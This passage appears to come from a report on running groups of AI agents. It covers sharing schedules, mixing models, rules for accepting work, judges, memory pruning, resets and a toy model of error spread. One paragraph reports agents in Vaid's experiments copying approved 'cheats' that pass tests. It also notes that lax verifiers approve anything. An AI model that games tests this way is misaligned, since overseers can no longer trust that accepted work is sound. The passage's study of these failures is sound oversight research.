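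Designers can also choose when agents share their work. Earlier experiments showed that agents can keep some variety by writing down their first ideas privately. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system of about 10,000 agents whose labs work apart between periodic conferences, so that they can test different approaches before everyone learns which one is ahead. One lab reported a way to train language models with about 30% less compute, but other labs that tested the idea disagree about the result. The team has not yet compared periodic conferences with constant sharing at the same cost, so it is not known which works better.

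Agents that work separately duplicate effort, and the separation causes harm when one agent knows something the others need immediately. The clinic agents could design a feature separately for a day and then compare designs, but an agent that learns patients are getting no reminders should tell the others at once.

### Which models to mix

Mixing models helped Pappu's mathematics team much more than the knowledge and logic team. With the same learned rules, the mathematics team scored 66.7% with three different models and 56.0% with three copies of o3-mini. The knowledge and logic team gained only about two points from mixing, and on the logic problems alone the copies did slightly better (58.7% against 56.0%).

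Kim and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested mixed groups on web research. Mixed groups with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed groups without a coordinator scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. The workers' ability mattered more than the coordinator's, so an operator who has to use some weaker models would probably do better to use the strong ones as workers.

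Pappu's team mixed three models and learned what each was good at. DeepSeek, for instance, produced useful alternative solutions that often contained errors, so one set of rules had only the other two models check them. Mixing models is reasonable when they make different mistakes and the group can recognise the better answer. When neither is true, adding a weaker model mostly adds wrong answers. Maintaining several models also takes more work.

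### Who may mark work as accepted

Deciding which work to accept matters more in a group than for a single agent because other agents build on accepted work. Gao and colleagues call it "champion pollution" when a lucky result becomes the champion, the starting point for every later experiment. Their system accepts a gain immediately only if it is more than twice the usual variation between runs. A smaller gain needs a second run that also beats the champion.

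A change that does nothing will beat the champion by luck about half the time, so a rule that accepts every apparent gain will accept about half of all useless changes. Under the stricter rule, a useless change has about a 2% chance of immediate acceptance and a 48% chance of getting a second run, which it wins half the time, for a total acceptance rate of about 26%. This assumes normally distributed scores and an accurate score for the champion. Requiring a third win would cut the rate to 14%, but each extra run uses compute and leads to the rejection of some small but real improvements.

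Much of the clinic's work has no numerical score, so an agent or a person has to judge it, and that judge can become the weak point. Pappu's knowledge and logic team produced at least one correct solution to 87.9% of its problems, but its judge chose a correct one only 72.8% of the time. Anthropic's guide warns that a verifier told only to check whether work is good will approve whatever it gets. It recommends explicit criteria and a limit on the number of revisions, after which a person decides. The guide bases this advice on experience with teams that build such systems and gives no measurements.

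An agent should therefore not be able to accept a change that it wrote or that it needs to finish its own job. Asaria and colleagues keep their sceptical agents from exchanging messages with the researchers they check, but haven't tested how much this helps. The arbiter also needs the authority to withdraw a faulty test. Otherwise it will approve cheats that pass the test, and in Vaid's experiments other agents copied cheats because they had been approved.

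A strict arbiter can also hold up the whole group, as Lin found when every change to the browser had to be correct. It would make sense for the clinic to fully review code that many other features use, but run only automatic tests on a change to the colour of a button.

### Probes, resets, pruning and fresh agents

Even a well-designed group needs maintenance. Most of the evidence about what works comes from single agents, so applying it to groups takes some guesswork.

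Repeated probes have the best support, at least as a way to measure decline. Zhu and colleagues also used theirs to find which part of the memory process was failing. Operators can use probes, though they don't repair anything, to see when a repair is due and whether it worked.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested a reset directly, on single agents doing long data analyses. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. One experiment cleared the agents' code environment once, partway through, but left the conversation in place. This slightly improved results on tasks where agents did badly or moderately well without a reset, but made them much worse where agents did well.

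Chance could produce this pattern, even though it seems to support resetting only when a group is in trouble. The researchers grouped tasks by how well agents did without a reset, then used those same scores as the baseline for measuring the reset's effect. A task that scored unusually low or high by luck will usually score closer to its average on a second attempt, even without a reset. A fairer test would use one set of runs to group the tasks and another to measure the effect. The harm to good runs is still a warning, because the reset deleted results that the agents were using.

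Restoring files also doesn't change what agents have already read. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), agents read a file that the test had altered, and kept repeating the wrong information after the test restored the file. An alert raised the number of correct answers from 15 to 23 out of 40. After the alert, 17 of the 18 agents that reread the file answered correctly, compared with 6 of the 22 that didn't reread it. After a reset, the operator should therefore restart the agents or make them reread the restored files.

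Restarting agents is common in practice. *Is this machine playing?* reports that a coding agent that ran for many hours often fell into idle loops, and that starting a fresh session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, the agent was told to update its memory files. This was a practical fix for one agent, with no reported comparison. Any mistake in the memory files carries over to the new session. Restarting can also replace an agent that has spent days on one part of the program with one that knows it less well.

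Results conflict on pruning, which means removing material from stored memory. In *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026), agents periodically stopped to group their recent failures, write a short rule for each group and delete the original records. Rules that were not reinforced gradually faded. Performance rose by 7.6 to 11.9 points in three settings, and stored memory fell by about 30%. Xiong and colleagues gained about 10 points on average by using selective storage and deletion together.

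In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), however, pruning made almost no difference. On simulated household tasks, for example, accuracy went from 40.0% to 40.4%. The memory held only hundreds of records, so there was little clutter to remove, and one of the pruning rules could hide useful records along with bad ones. Replacing records with rules may also be a mistake, since the agents in Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's earlier comparison did better with the raw records. It seems safest to move old records to an archive that agents don't normally search. An operator can then restore them if probe results get worse, or use them to trace where a bad rule came from.

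Scheduled resets of a whole group remain mostly a proposal. Lin's team used periodic fresh starts but published no comparison with a group that ran without them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that researchers often describe ways to roll an agent back but almost never measure how well it recovers. They also haven't agreed on what counts as recovery. For the clinic, a practical definition would be that the group returns to its Monday scores on the probes and stays there for several rounds.

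### A schedule worked through

We can use the toy model to see what a schedule might achieve. Each round, with copying, a correct item goes wrong with probability 0.02 + 0.05*e*, where *e* is the share of items already wrong, and the agents repair a wrong item with probability 0.03.

Now suppose the operator restores a fully correct record after every fifth round. Starting from zero, the share of wrong items over the five rounds is 2.0%, 4.0%, 6.0%, 8.0% and 9.9%, and then the cycle starts again. Alternatively, the operator never resets but adds an external check that raises the chance of repair to 0.18. The share after the next round is then

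e + 0.02 − 0.15e − 0.05e²

which settles at about 13%.

| Rounds | No maintenance | Reset every five rounds (just before the reset) | External check, no resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| 40 | 54% | 9.9% | 12.8% |

Resets work here because they leave very few mistakes in the record to copy. Without any copying, the share after five rounds would be 9.0%, only slightly lower than 9.9%. If the operator also used the check, they could reset every ten rounds and the share would peak at 10.5%.

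Blocking mistakes before the group accepts them works faster than repairing them later. If an arbiter blocked five sixths of new mistakes and the chance of repair stayed at 0.03, the share would be about 3% after ten rounds, compared with 10.5% for the check that repairs mistakes. Both would eventually settle at 13%.

These figures depend on invented probabilities, but an operator can estimate the interval from real data. The record's error rate initially rises by about two percentage points per round, so a limit of 10% allows about five rounds. If the clinic's probes and spot checks show a rise of one point per round, ten rounds would be a reasonable first guess. The interval should be shorter if mistakes arrive in sudden bursts.

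The least realistic assumption is that a fully correct record exists. The clinic program grows every day, so going back to Monday's version would remove features agents have built since. In practice, the operator would restore the last version that passed every test, including the hidden ones, then put back the later changes that pass review. Some mistakes will get through. If each reset removes only half the wrong items, the peak settles at about 19% instead of 9.9%.

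A full rollback also discards good work. If a group has merged 100 changes since the last good version and 10 are faulty, restoring that version removes the 90 sound changes too. It also removes any record of approaches that failed in that time, so agents may try them again. Gao's group avoids this by keeping its list of dead ends when the teams reorganise. The clinic's operator can likewise keep a reviewed list of dead ends, along with warnings about known faults and the reasons for important decisions, outside the part of the record that gets reset.

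Restoring an older version of the program can't undo everything the agents have done. If they have already sent patients a reminder, the restored program may send it again because its record of the first message is gone. The survey of lasting memory describes this problem and a related one, in which a rollback revives a permission that should have expired. The operator needs a separate log of messages, payments and permissions that resets don't change, and agents should check it before they act. It is also worth saving a full copy of the damaged state, because the comparison runs that could explain the decline need it.
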